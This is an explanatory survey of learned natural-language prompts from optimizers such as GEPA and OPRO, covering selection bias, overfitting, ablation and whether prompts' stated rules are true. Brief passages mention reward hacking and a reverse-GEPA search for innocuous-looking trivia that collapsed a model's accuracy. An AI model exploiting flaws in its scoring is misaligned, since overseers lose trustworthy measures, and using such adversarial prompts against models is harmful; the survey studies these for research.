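# Whether learned natural-language prompts can be read and relied on

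## How prompts are learned, and four questions to ask of one

A learned prompt is an instruction for a language model that a search procedure has written, tested and kept because it raised a score. A second language model usually does the writing, so the prompt is in ordinary English, often a page or more long, with headings and numbered rules. It reads like notes by someone who has worked out how to do the task. A higher score does not establish that the prompt's statements are true, or that the model does better for the reasons stated in it.

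A language model continues whatever text it receives, and that text is its prompt. In most applications, the prompt consists of the user's question and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before every question. The model's response also depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer who wants better answers on some task can change the weights by training the model further, or can keep them fixed and rewrite the system prompt. Prompt learning automates the rewriting. The prompt optimizer is the program that proposes and tests new wordings, the optimizer model is the language model that writes them, and the target model is the model that receives the prompt and does the task. The search starts from a seed prompt, typically one plain sentence, and researchers measure any gain against it.

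People search over prompts mostly for practical reasons. Further training is expensive and often needs a lot of data, as Melcer, Chen and colleagues note in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), and many of the best models are available only through an interface that doesn't give outsiders access to the weights. Wording also affects results in ways that a person writing prompts by hand cannot foresee. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2-L model grade-school arithmetic problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The model got 34.0% right with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", but only 58.8% with a longer sentence that means nearly the same thing and begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way".

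Stated formally, the search has a simple aim. Write $f(x;p)$ for the answer that the target model, with its weights frozen, gives to item $x$ under prompt $p$. Each training item $x_i$ comes with some information $m_i$ for marking it, such as the correct answer or a set of software tests, and a scoring rule $\mu$ turns the answer and the marking information into a number between 0 and 1. The prompt optimizer looks for

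$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu\big(f(x_i;p),\,m_i\big),$$

the prompt with the highest average score over the $N$ training items. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the real goal as the expected score over all tasks of the kind, within a fixed budget of runs. Nobody can compute that expectation, so the average over some tens or hundreds of items stands in for it, and researchers then check the chosen prompt on held-out items that played no part in writing or selecting it. The formula places no condition on $p$ beyond its score. A true explanation, a false one and a string of gibberish all qualify as candidates.

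### One turn of the loop in GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues introduced and that several later studies test or build on. It uses two sets of training items: a feedback set, from which the optimizer model learns, and a selection set, used to compare candidate prompts. The candidate pool starts with only the seed prompt. One turn of the loop runs as follows.

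1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool. For every item in the selection set it notes which prompts have the best score so far. It drops prompts that others dominate and draws one of the rest at random, with a chance proportional to the number of items on which that prompt leads.
2. The target model runs with the parent prompt on a small batch from the feedback set, three items in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. GEPA records the outputs, the reasoning and tool calls, the scores, and any written feedback from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message or the names of documents that a search missed.
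3. The optimizer model reads the parent prompt together with these records and writes a new version. Its own instructions include the line "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", and direct it to put those facts into the prompt along with any strategy that seems to generalize.
4. The target model runs the new prompt on the same small batch. If the score does not improve, GEPA discards the new prompt.
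5. If the score improves, the target model runs the new prompt on the whole selection set, and the prompt joins the pool with its item-by-item scores.

GEPA repeats this loop until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. If a system chains several model calls, each with its own prompt, each iteration rewrites one of those prompts.

GEPA has an unusual rule for choosing the parent, the prompt it rewrites next. Suppose that, of four items, prompt A solves items 1, 2 and 3, while prompt B solves only items 3 and 4. A has the better average, but B stays eligible because it alone solves item 4. A leads or ties on three items and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with this rule, against 6.1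 points when the search always rewrote the current best prompt.

GEPA raised the same model's average score across six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights by rewarding good answers, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per task, at least three times as many as GEPA used. It beat GEPA on only one task, a mathematics competition. GEPA therefore works in the sense that it finds prompts that score higher on items it has not seen.

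### Other ways to search

OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, gives the optimizer model much less information. It receives a list of earlier instructions with their training accuracies, worst first, and a few sample problems, but no description of the target model's errors. It then has to propose an instruction that would score higher. The best instructions it found are short. PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on GSM8K with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" and 79.9% with "Break this down."

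Textual-gradient methods are modeled on neural-network training. In the version that Melcer and colleagues describe, the program first asks a language model how an answer should change to earn a better evaluation, then asks how the system prompt should change to produce such an answer, and finally asks for the rewritten prompt. The written criticism serves as the gradient, which in numerical training is the direction in which to adjust each weight. Some versions adopt every rewrite immediately, while others first test it on separate items. These methods differ from GEPA mainly in that they usually keep revising one current prompt, whereas GEPA draws parents from a varied pool. Melcer and colleagues' experiments are evidence against taking the analogy literally.

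Demonstration selection searches over solved examples. MIPROv2, an optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues compare with GEPA, collects examples that the system has solved, drafts instructions, and uses a statistical model of past scores to predict which combination of instruction and examples will do best. Much of what the target model can learn from such a prompt is implicit in the examples and never stated.

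### A learned prompt beside its seed

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on competition mathematics from the benchmark MATH-500, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target model. The seed prompt was "Solve the math problem. Give the final answer inside `\boxed{}`." The box is a typesetting command that lets a program find the answer. The first rewrite added a rule to output only the box and a preference for exact values over decimals, and raised the score on the selection set from 0.859 to 0.868. A second rewrite added a rule for multiple-choice answers and some mathematical reminders, and scored 0.919. GEPA rejected two further rewrites after testing them on the small batch. It kept another, which scored 0.912, because it led on some items, but returned the 0.919 version. That prompt fills most of a page and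 contains very different kinds of sentences.

| Fragment of the learned prompt | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| "Work carefully and verify your computation" | Generic advice, which would fit almost any task |
| "output ONLY the final answer inside `\boxed{}`" | A rule about format |
| "write `12\pi`, not 37.7" | A convention of the answer key |
| "the equation z = c describes a Plane" | A textbook fact about cylindrical coordinates |
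| "Any explanatory text, labels, or surrounding sentences will be considered incorrect" | A claim about the scoring, and a false one: the scorer takes the last boxed expression and ignores text around it |

The learned prompt raised the share of correct answers on 250 held-out problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Giummarra and colleagues checked every item whose mark had changed and found that 18 had gone from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the target model under the seed prompt had used up its output allowance without producing a readable boxed answer. In the other six it had the right value in a form the scorer did not accept, such as 106 where the key had 106 degrees. They found no case in which the learned prompt had demonstrably repaired faulty mathematics, although the 12 empty outputs left no reasoning to inspect. On this evidence, the prompt helped mainly by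 getting the model to give answers the scorer could accept, even though it reads as a guide to solving problems.

### Why useless and false sentences survive

GEPA's loop contains no step that checks a single sentence. Suppose the optimizer model adds two sentences, $a$ and $b$, to a parent prompt $p$, and the average score $S$ rises by five points:

$$S(p+a+b)-S(p)=0.05.$$

Sentence $a$ may have produced the whole gain while $b$ did nothing, or $a$ may have raised the score by seven points while $b$ lowered it by two. The search keeps both sentences either way because it compares whole prompts, and later rewrites start from a text that contains $b$. The optimizer model may happen to drop $b$ at some point, but if $b$ is harmless, dropping it won't improve the score.

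False statements get through the same way. The optimizer model is a likely source of them, because it is told to collect specialist facts and works from only a handful of examples. Agrawal and colleagues published a prompt from a system for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The prompt includes "Stan Kroenke owns Sports Direct and Arsenal F.C." as an example of a clear, well-connected summary. Kroenke does own Arsenal, but Sports Direct was founded by Mike Ashley, as the next rule in the prompt correctly states. The system scored 64.3 on held-out questions, up from 42.3 with the seed prompts, but it uses four prompts together, so its score can't be used to judge the Kroenke line.

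Luck also lets sentences in. If an optimizer tries $k$ prompts that are really no better than the seed, and keeps whichever looks best on $n$ items, the winner will appear to be better by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the difference in score between prompt and seed varies from item to item. Giummarra and colleagues use this as a rule of thumb, since successive candidates resemble one another and the formula treats them as independent. In their own HotpotQA run with DeepSeek, $n$ was 100, $k$ was 9 and $\sigma$ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. The long and detailed prompt that GEPA returned had gained only 1.3 points on the selection set. On 500 held-out questions it came out 0.8 points below the one-line seed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

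Studying optimization logs does not help much either. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, used them to look for the kinds of edit that raise scores. Optimizers tend to change several features of a prompt at once, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. Gong and Wen's main analysis covered 2,095 revisions and included 60 tests, each pairing one feature of the wording with one type of task. Only two associations survived correction for the number of tests, both on sequential tasks. Redundant material was associated with lower scores, and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning with higher ones. Gong and Wen do not claim that either relationship is causal.

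To find out what a sentence in a prompt does, you have to remove it and run the model again, which researchers call an ablation. The results can be surprising. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a word problem about workers assembling a puzzle, with an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. Deleting that instruction changed none of five sampled answers, while deleting the requirement to convert units changed all five. Ablation can also show that learned wording helps. When *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) restored the original task description in its optimized prompts, scores fell by 0.10 on average over five datasets and by 0.28 on GSM8K. Some optimizers build this check into the search. The one in *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) masks each segment of the prompt in turn and records how much the error grows, which requires extra runs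 for every segment. GEPA's standard loop does not include these runs.

### Readable, accurate, effective, faithful

A learned prompt can therefore be good in one respect and bad in another, so it helps to consider four properties separately. The examples below use a hypothetical target model that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and a scorer that accepts only one-word answers.

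| Property | The question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Can a person understand the text? | "Reviews that mention the price are always negative." Readable but not accurate: the meaning is clear and the claim is false. |
| Accurate | Are its claims about the task and the world true? | "Some reviews are positive and some are negative." Accurate but not effective: the score stays where it was. |
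| Effective | Does it raise the score on held-out items? | "Count the adjectives, then answer in one word." Effective but not faithful: the one-word answers bring the gain and the counting changes nothing. |
| Faithful | Do its parts change behaviour in the way, and for the reason, that their wording states? | "Answer in one word." Faithful, if the answers become shorter and the score rises for that reason. |

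Each property needs a different kind of evidence. Reading the prompt is enough to judge the property in the first row of the table. Judging accuracy requires checking the prompt's claims against the facts, or against the scoring program when they are about scoring. Measuring effectiveness requires held-out items, and testing faithfulness requires an ablation or some other controlled change to the text.

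A prompt can pass the test in one row without passing the tests in the rows above it. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods which search purely for text that makes a given answer likely consistently end in "pseudoprompts", unintelligible strings that are effective without being readable. Sensible instructions can also lower performance. Giummarra and colleagues wrote a HotpotQA prompt by hand, with rules such as using only the supplied paragraphs and replying with a short answer, and it lowered DeepSeek's score for word overlap with the correct answer from 0.815 to 0.794. Their learned mathematics prompt is readable, effective, accurate apart from its claim about scoring, and faithful in its format rules, but there is no evidence that its advice to verify one's computation had any effect.

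### Two expectations

One argument for reading learned prompts is that the search changes only the text and leaves the model's weights frozen, so whatever it has learned must be in the text, where a careful reader can find it. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) relies on this argument when it treats the interpretability of a learned prompt as the strongest evidence that the search had learned something real. The prompt tells a model to describe code files. The search had added specific demands, such as listing all imports and stating the exact values of constants, which matched known failures of earlier descriptions. On files outside the search, the fidelity of the descriptions rose from 0.5 to 1.0. The same reasoning makes prompt learning attractive for exposing reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule.

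But this argument has a gap. Although only the text changed, the target model's weights determine how it responds to that text, and a phrase can trigger a behavior already in the weights without describing that behavior. For example, the best instruction in Yang and colleagues' table began with "Take a deep breath", even though a language model doesn't breathe. This suggests the opposite expectation, that a learned prompt is an input that happens to work and that it resembles an explanation only because a language model wrote it.

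Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that make a model do worse. The resulting prompt kept the task and the required answer format but added a few pieces of trivia, including that honey never spoils and that the Nile is the longest river. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number. The prompt is written entirely in plain English, yet no reader would have predicted this effect from it.

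The two expectations lead to different predictions about the same experiments. If the learned strategy is in the text, deleting the sentences that state it should remove the gain, and a text about something else should bring no gain. If the text is only an input that works, the gain may survive replacing the content with unrelated material, and an innocuous line may matter more than the rule that looks important.

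## A research agent's prompt tested on 500 unseen tasks

Both expectations assume that a learned prompt really does better than its seed. A score from the search is weak evidence of that, because the search picked the prompt for its high score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on an AI system that writes research reports, then compared the learned prompt with the seed on 500 tasks whose topics were not used in the search. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. On the 24 tasks that GEPA had used to choose the prompt, the rise was more than twice as large, from 0.672 to 0.874.

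### The agent and its score

The system answers factual questions with a cited report. An orchestrator plans the work and writes the report, while a researcher searches a fixed collection of news articles for evidence. Each has its own system prompt, and GEPA rewrote both. GPT-5.4 was the target model and GPT-5.5 the optimizer model. Every report receives a score between 0 and 1:

$$R=g\,(0.25L+0.30C+0.30F+0.15N).$$

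The gate $g$ is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a report with a wrong answer scores zero. $L$ is the share of citations that lead to a page in the collection, $C$ the share whose page is about the claim, and $F$ the share whose page supports the specific claim. $N$ is a check on the numbering. Language models judge $C$ and $F$ and settle borderline cases of $g$. One author labeled a sample of citations without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the model judging $F$ on 80% of 45 pairs.

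GEPA had a budget of 240 runs and produced six new candidates. It returned the fourth, which had the best validation score. That candidate's two prompts totaled 3,611 words, up from 1,069 in the seed. The new rules required the agent to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. The last two candidates were even longer and scored lower.

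### Three separate sets of tasks

An experiment of this kind has a training set (GEPA's feedback set), a validation set (GEPA's selection set), and a held-out test set. If test items leak into training, the optimizer model can write their answers into the prompt. If they leak into validation, the reported score includes any luck that helped the prompt get selected.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much leaking test items into training can matter. Their optimizer used GPT-5 to write prompts for deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. When they kept 64 test items out of the search, the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 47. When they gave GPT-5 the same 64 items as feedback, the number rose to 61.

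Lumer and colleagues split the research agent's tasks by topic, so that no topic appeared in more than one set. Several questions can come from one news article, and a random split could have put them in different sets, where a fact learned from one question might answer another. The training and validation sets each had 24 tasks on 12 topics, and the test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics.

### Comparing two prompts task by task

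Research tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Under either prompt, scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of almost 0.3, nearly four times the gain of 0.079. Most of that variation has nothing to do with the prompt. A paired comparison removes much of it by running both prompts on the same task and subtracting one score from the other. If $d_i$ is the difference on task $i$, the estimated gain and its standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, are

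$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. A task that is hard under both prompts now adds little noise, since its difficulty cancels out.

The reported effect size implies that $s_d$ was about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.014 on 500 tasks. A bootstrap, which resamples the tasks to see how much the average moves, gave a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. Without pairing, the same precision would have required about 800 tasks for each prompt. The bootstrap interval could be too narrow because tasks on the same topic may succeed or fail together, but the average score with the learned prompt also rose on 166 topics and fell on only 80.

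The learned prompt did better than the seed prompt on 287 of the 500 tasks, worse on 147 and equally well on 66. Most of the large losses came from the gate. Putting the answer first makes the agent more assertive, and on some tasks it committed to a wrong answer where the agent with the seed prompt had hedged, which could lower the score from nearly 0.9 to 0. In a sample of 200 test tasks, the gate changed from 0 to 1 on 12 tasks and from 1 to 0 on 6.

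Lumer and colleagues repeated the whole search twice with different random seeds. Each search produced a different prompt, and all three prompts improved performance on the same 500 test tasks.

| Search | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Tasks better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 287 / 66 / 147 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 348 / 39 / 113 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 309 / 46 / 145 |

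The gain is therefore not the result of one fortunate search. How far validation overstated it varied widely, from 0.034 to 0.160.

### How luck inflates the winner's score

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how large this overstatement can be. Suppose that every item is either right or wrong and that a prompt's true accuracy is 50%. Its measured accuracy on $n$ items has a standard error of

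$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}},$$

which is about 10 percentage points for 24 items and about 2 for 500. Now suppose that a search tries 20 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of 20 independent measurements lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. With 24 items, the winner will appear to be about 19 points better than it is, and with 500 items about 4 points better. (The rule of thumb in the previous section would give 25 points for the 24 items. It overshoots when there are few candidates.) Like that rule, this calculation treats the candidates as independent, so the inflation in a real search is usually smaller.

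The research agent's figures are about as large as this reasoning would lead us to expect. One prompt's average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. The winning prompt scored 0.093 higher on validation than on the test set, or about 1.5 standard errors, while the best of six equally good candidates would on average score 1.27 standard errors above its true mean. The seed also happened to score 0.030 lower on validation than on the test set, so the gain over the seed was 0.123 larger on validation. Lumer and colleagues also consider selection from a small sample under a noisy judge the most likely explanation, but they did not test it directly by repeating the search with a larger validation set.

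The same bias affects experiments on real users. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, rewrote the system prompt of a mental-health chatbot over eight cycles. In each cycle they gave randomly chosen users different candidate prompts and adopted the one with the largest positive effect on next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day, provided it passed safety checks. Multiplying the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%. But each of those gains belonged to a winner, so Zhu and colleagues pulled every estimate toward the average effect of all the candidates:

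$$\hat\theta=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu).$$

Here $y$ is the measured gain, $s$ its standard error, $\mu$ the average effect across candidates and $\tau$ the spread of their true effects. The correction pulls noisier measurements more strongly toward the average. In the first cycle, it reduced the measured gain from 5.91%, with a standard error of 5.00%, to 1.63%. It reduced the total gain over all eight cycles to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. More than half of the apparent improvement was luck, but the rest was still distinguishable from zero.

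### The answer key in the prompt

Another possible cause of the research agent's extra validation gain is a list of training questions that the optimizer model wrote into the winning prompt. The list includes the answers and the addresses of the source pages, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts", and fills nearly half of the prompt. Across the seven prompts in the search, the validation score rose with the share of text taken up by this list, with a correlation of 0.83.

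The design of the experiment is evidence against that. Validation shared no topics with training, so a list of training answers could help little with validation questions. The same series of rewrites also added both the list and the citation rules to the prompt, which would produce the correlation even if the list had no effect.

Lumer and colleagues then tested the list where it was most likely to help, by running both prompts on the 24 training questions. The learned prompt gained 0.090, close to its gain on unseen topics. With only 24 tasks, the margin of error is about ±0.13, so this gain alone doesn't rule out a sizable benefit from the list. The gate is more informative. The seed prompt had already answered 22 of the 24 questions correctly, so an answer key could have helped the agent find the answer on only two, and the learned prompt's total was also 22.

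On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics with memorized answers and 0.154 for the others. Lumer and colleagues take this as a sign that the list slightly interferes, but each group had only 48 questions. Their results show that this list was useless for an agent that could already find nearly all the answers by searching. A system without a search tool, or one that often faces the same questions, might well benefit from such a list.

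### What an average hides

Mitra and Mahmud tracked individual items through 19 optimization runs on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini as target models. Seventeen runs returned an edited prompt. Across those 17, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Validation accuracy improved in 12 runs, but test accuracy fell by one item in three of those.

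The gap here is unlikely to come from copied answers. The optimizer model's instructions forbade reusing the scenario of any item it had seen, even with the names changed. Mitra and Mahmud searched all 19 returned prompts for eight-word sequences that appeared in the benchmark files. They found none in 16 prompts, and only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false options in the other three. This check would miss a paraphrase. Even without copying, a prompt search can overstate its gains through luck in the selection. In these experiments, it can also do so because the optimizer model saw the validation items from the second round on.

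Each edited prompt fixed some items and broke others. A selection of the results shows how much of this movement disappears in the average.

| Task and target model | Validation change (points) | Test change (points) | Test items | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format constraints, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 42 | 12 | 2 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 38 | 10 | 0 |
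| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 49 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 49 | 8 | 9 |
| Exam questions in six subjects, GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 393 | 31 | 23 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 30 | 3 | 4 |

A paired comparison of right-or-wrong items requires only these counts. If $b$ items go from wrong to right and $c$ from right to wrong, the net gain is $b-c$ items, and its standard error is $\sqrt{b+c}$ if the prompts are equally good. On the format task, the net gain was 10 items with a standard error of 3.7. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 12 to 2 about once in 80 comparisons. On the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, more than a third of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the net change was one item with a standard error of 4.1. This is compatible with no effect on accuracy, or with a moderate effect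 in either direction.

Some of that movement would have happened without any edit, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run. When Mitra and Mahmud tested an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 format items, one result changed. With the same target model, ten results changed after their optimizer edited the prompt. The edits therefore seem to cause most of the movement on that task, though this comparison relies on only one repeated run.

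The hearsay prompt learned for GPT-4.1 Mini inspires more confidence than its results justify. The seed prompt was only an instruction to decide whether the statement was hearsay. The learned version sets out six steps, which cover whether there is an assertion, whether someone made it out of court, what the evidence is meant to prove, and so on through the exceptions. The steps follow the outline of the federal rule that defines hearsay, and someone could use them to study for a law exam. The learned prompt raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, a gain of five items out of 25, but on the test set the number of correct answers rose only from 35 to 36 out of 49.

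### Rules that fit the training items too closely

Luck in selection would inflate the chosen prompt's score even if all the prompts were equally good. Overfitting is a different problem, in which the prompt changes behavior in ways that help on the training items but not on others. In prompt learning, this can happen as the optimizer model adds a rule for each training item that went wrong.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, illustrate the difference between a broad and a narrow rule with a counting task. "List each item in the input one by one" applies to every question. A rule that tomatoes count as vegetables applies only to questions with tomatoes in them. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

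$$I(p)=|p|\,\big(1-\bar s(p)\big),$$

where $|p|$ is its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and $\bar s(p)$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules are relevant. A long prompt made up of broad rules has a low value, and so does a short prompt with one narrow rule. The value is high when a prompt is both long and narrow. Their optimizer, TextReg, discards feedback that seems to concern a single case, keeps a record of corrections that recur, and asks for a more general or shorter version when a rewrite has drifted the wrong way.

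The TextReg experiments used prompts found on puzzles with three objects and tested them on similar puzzles with five and seven. On five-object puzzles about tracking swapped objects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.7% with TextReg's prompts and 69.7% with those from TextGrad, a textual-gradient optimizer. On five-object deduction puzzles, Phi-3.5 Mini scored 57.0% with a fixed request to reason step by step, 46.1% with TextGrad's prompts and 57.9% with TextReg's, so on that task TextReg's prompts mostly avoided a loss relative to the fixed request.

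These results are consistent with the account of narrow rules but do not rule out other explanations. Fu and colleagues never measure $\bar s(p)$ and only have a language model judge whether a rewrite has made the rules broader or narrower. The search also ran on a different model from the four used in the tests, so a prompt could fail because of the new puzzles or the new model. Gong and Wen found a correlation between redundant material and lower scores on sequential tasks, which gives some independent support to the idea that surplus text does harm but does not show causation.

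Two apparent cases of overfitting are less clear given their sample sizes. One comes from FiNER, a task in which a model assigns financial terms to fine-grained categories. SAGE, the optimizer of Zhu and colleagues, uses several AI agents that write and run code to analyze errors. It kept adding rules for telling categories apart until the prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, while prompts from two simpler search methods leveled off near 3,000. SAGE had the highest training accuracy of the three, and Zhu and colleagues attribute its "poor test transfer" to the growth of the prompt.

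SAGE's prompts nevertheless scored 76.5% on the test set, compared with 77.5% and 76.2% for the simpler methods and 70.7% with no optimization. One percentage point is about four of the 441 items. The extra 9,000 tokens did not help on unseen items, but there is little evidence that they hurt. SAGE's prompts are also not always long. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps, they were about 1,500 tokens, half the length of the best-scoring method's prompts, and scored within a point of them.

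In the other case, *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let a single AI agent run the whole search, including deciding what to test and when to backtrack. The agent was working on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and added advice for particular areas of mathematics. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, below the seed prompt's 51.1%. The agent wrote in its notes that such additions "hurt validation generalization even when they help train" and spent the rest of the search removing material.

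The validation set had 45 problems, each run five times. The fall from 51.1% to 50.2% is a difference of two answers out of 225, far too few to show that the advice did harm, but it does show that the training gain did not carry over. The agent submitted a prompt it had never validated, which scored 52.0% on the test set. The prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%, a difference of four answers out of 150. On another task, the agent validated one prompt a second time and got a score 4.2 points lower. It then decided to trust only consistent improvements of three to five points. Its lesson about mathematics called for the same caution.

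A short addition to a prompt can sometimes help as much as a list of rules. In *FAPO*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026) used the coding agent Claude Code to improve prompts for a security task, in which a model reads a description of a software vulnerability and names the type of weakness from a standard catalog. Some types are special cases of others, so a model may identify the flaw correctly and still give an answer that is too general or too specific. For one small security model, the successful prompt specified the "standard NVD abstraction level", which refers to the conventions of the US National Vulnerability Database. Accuracy on 827 test cases rose from 71.0% to 73.0%, or by about 17 cases.

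That phrase names a convention without explaining it, so it can help only if the model has already learned the convention in training. On the test set, a related model improved from 63.9% to 71.0% with a prompt that was shorter than its previous one and mentioned the same database's conventions. It gained less on the 173 development cases, going from 76.3% to 80.4%. GPT-5 did best with explicit rules for easily confused types, gaining 7.0 points in development and 4.0 on the test set.

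### How much overfitting to expect

Learning theory gives a reason to expect little overfitting when prompts are short. Fix a probability $P(p)$ for every possible prompt before looking at the data, for instance the probability that a language model would write that text. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result then guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all prompts at once, that

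$$S(p)\ \ge\ \hat S(p)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $\hat S(p)$ is the average score on the $n$ items used in the search and $S(p)$ is the true average over all items of that kind. The guarantee holds however the search proceeds, because it covers every prompt that the search could have returned. Its strength depends on how surprising the text is. There are few short, natural instructions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a thousand items by accident. There are vastly many pages of specific rules.

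Some invented but plausible numbers show the difference. A brief instruction with $P(p)=e^{-20}$, scored on 1,000 items, has a true score no more than about 11 points below its measured one, at 95% confidence. For a prompt as long as the research agent's, scored on 24 items, the formula allows a shortfall of more than 100 points if each word multiplies the probability by $e^{-3}$, so it guarantees nothing. The search data therefore can't show whether the prompt has overfitted. A fresh test set can, because by then there is only one prompt to judge and the term $\ln(1/P(p))$ drops out. On 500 new items, the shortfall is at most about 5.5 points, whatever the length of the prompt.

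In practice, even methods that rewrite prompts freely do not always overfit to the training items. Melcer and colleagues found that their textual-gradient prompts did not. This is compatible with the losses that Fu and colleagues observed, since the two results concern different kinds of unseen item. The bound, like an ordinary test set, covers new items of the same kind as those in the search, so it does not apply when the number of objects in a problem rises from three to seven.

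### What a gain on unseen tasks leaves open

The research agent's prompt passed a demanding test of effectiveness, with a gain of 0.079 on 500 unseen tasks. But the test compared two whole prompts, so it can't show which sentences produced the gain or whether those sentences are true. Several entries in the prompt's answer key disagree with the dataset's own answers. These errors did not prevent the gain on the unseen tasks, where the agent had no use for those entries.

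There is some circumstantial evidence that the citation rules work as written. Each rule addresses a failure identified in the feedback, and the matching parts of the score improved. On 200 test tasks, the share of citations leading to a page in the collection rose from 0.827 to 0.913, and the share that supported their claim rose from 0.527 to 0.622. Lumer and colleagues also repeated the search with feedback reduced to a single number. On 120 unseen tasks, the resulting prompts scored 0.021 below the seed, while searches with feedback on each part of the score produced a gain of 0.075. With two searches for each version, this suggests that the optimizer model needs feedback on what went wrong to write useful rules, but it does not show that the target model improves by following them. In a small sample of six, the agent also read about 32% more text per question with the learned prompt,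 and the extra reading may account for part of the gain.

Lumer and colleagues came closest to testing the rules when they deleted the memorized answers and kept the rest. They call the result a hand-written recipe, but it is an ablation of the learned prompt. On 100 test tasks, the seed scored 0.684, the rules without the answers 0.731, and the full prompt 0.767. Taken at face value, the rules produced 57% of the gain and the apparently useless answer key produced the rest. Both shares are uncertain, because the 95% interval for the gain from the rules (−0.011 to 0.106) and the interval for the gain from adding the answers back (−0.021 to 0.096) both include zero. The full prompt did beat the seed, but 100 tasks were too few to show which part of it was responsible.

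## Prompts about something else that still raise scores

If a learned prompt works through the strategy it states, a prompt about some other subject should not raise scores. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for prompts unrelated to the task. A model with 27 billion weights averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks with the prompts they found, such as one about an archivist burning scrolls, and 59.8% with a request to think step by step. But the experiment limited every response to 256 tokens, and many of the winning prompts call for very few words, so shorter answers could explain much of the gain.

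### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, studied natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences. Some added proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that". Others added misleading text, such as a question about whether the text was sports news, or irrelevant text, such as a remark about overboiling bonito flakes. The rest added no words to the two sentences.

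In most of the experiments, the models first learned from 4 to 256 solved examples. Every model, up to GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, did as well with the irrelevant templates as with the proper instructions, however many examples it had. The models did far worse with templates that had no words. Misleading templates gave mixed results, though every model did better with proper instructions than with at least one of two kinds of misleading template. Without examples, only the T0 models, which had been trained on hundreds of written prompts, did much better than guessing. T0++, the version with the most such training, was the only model whose accuracy differed across all the categories.

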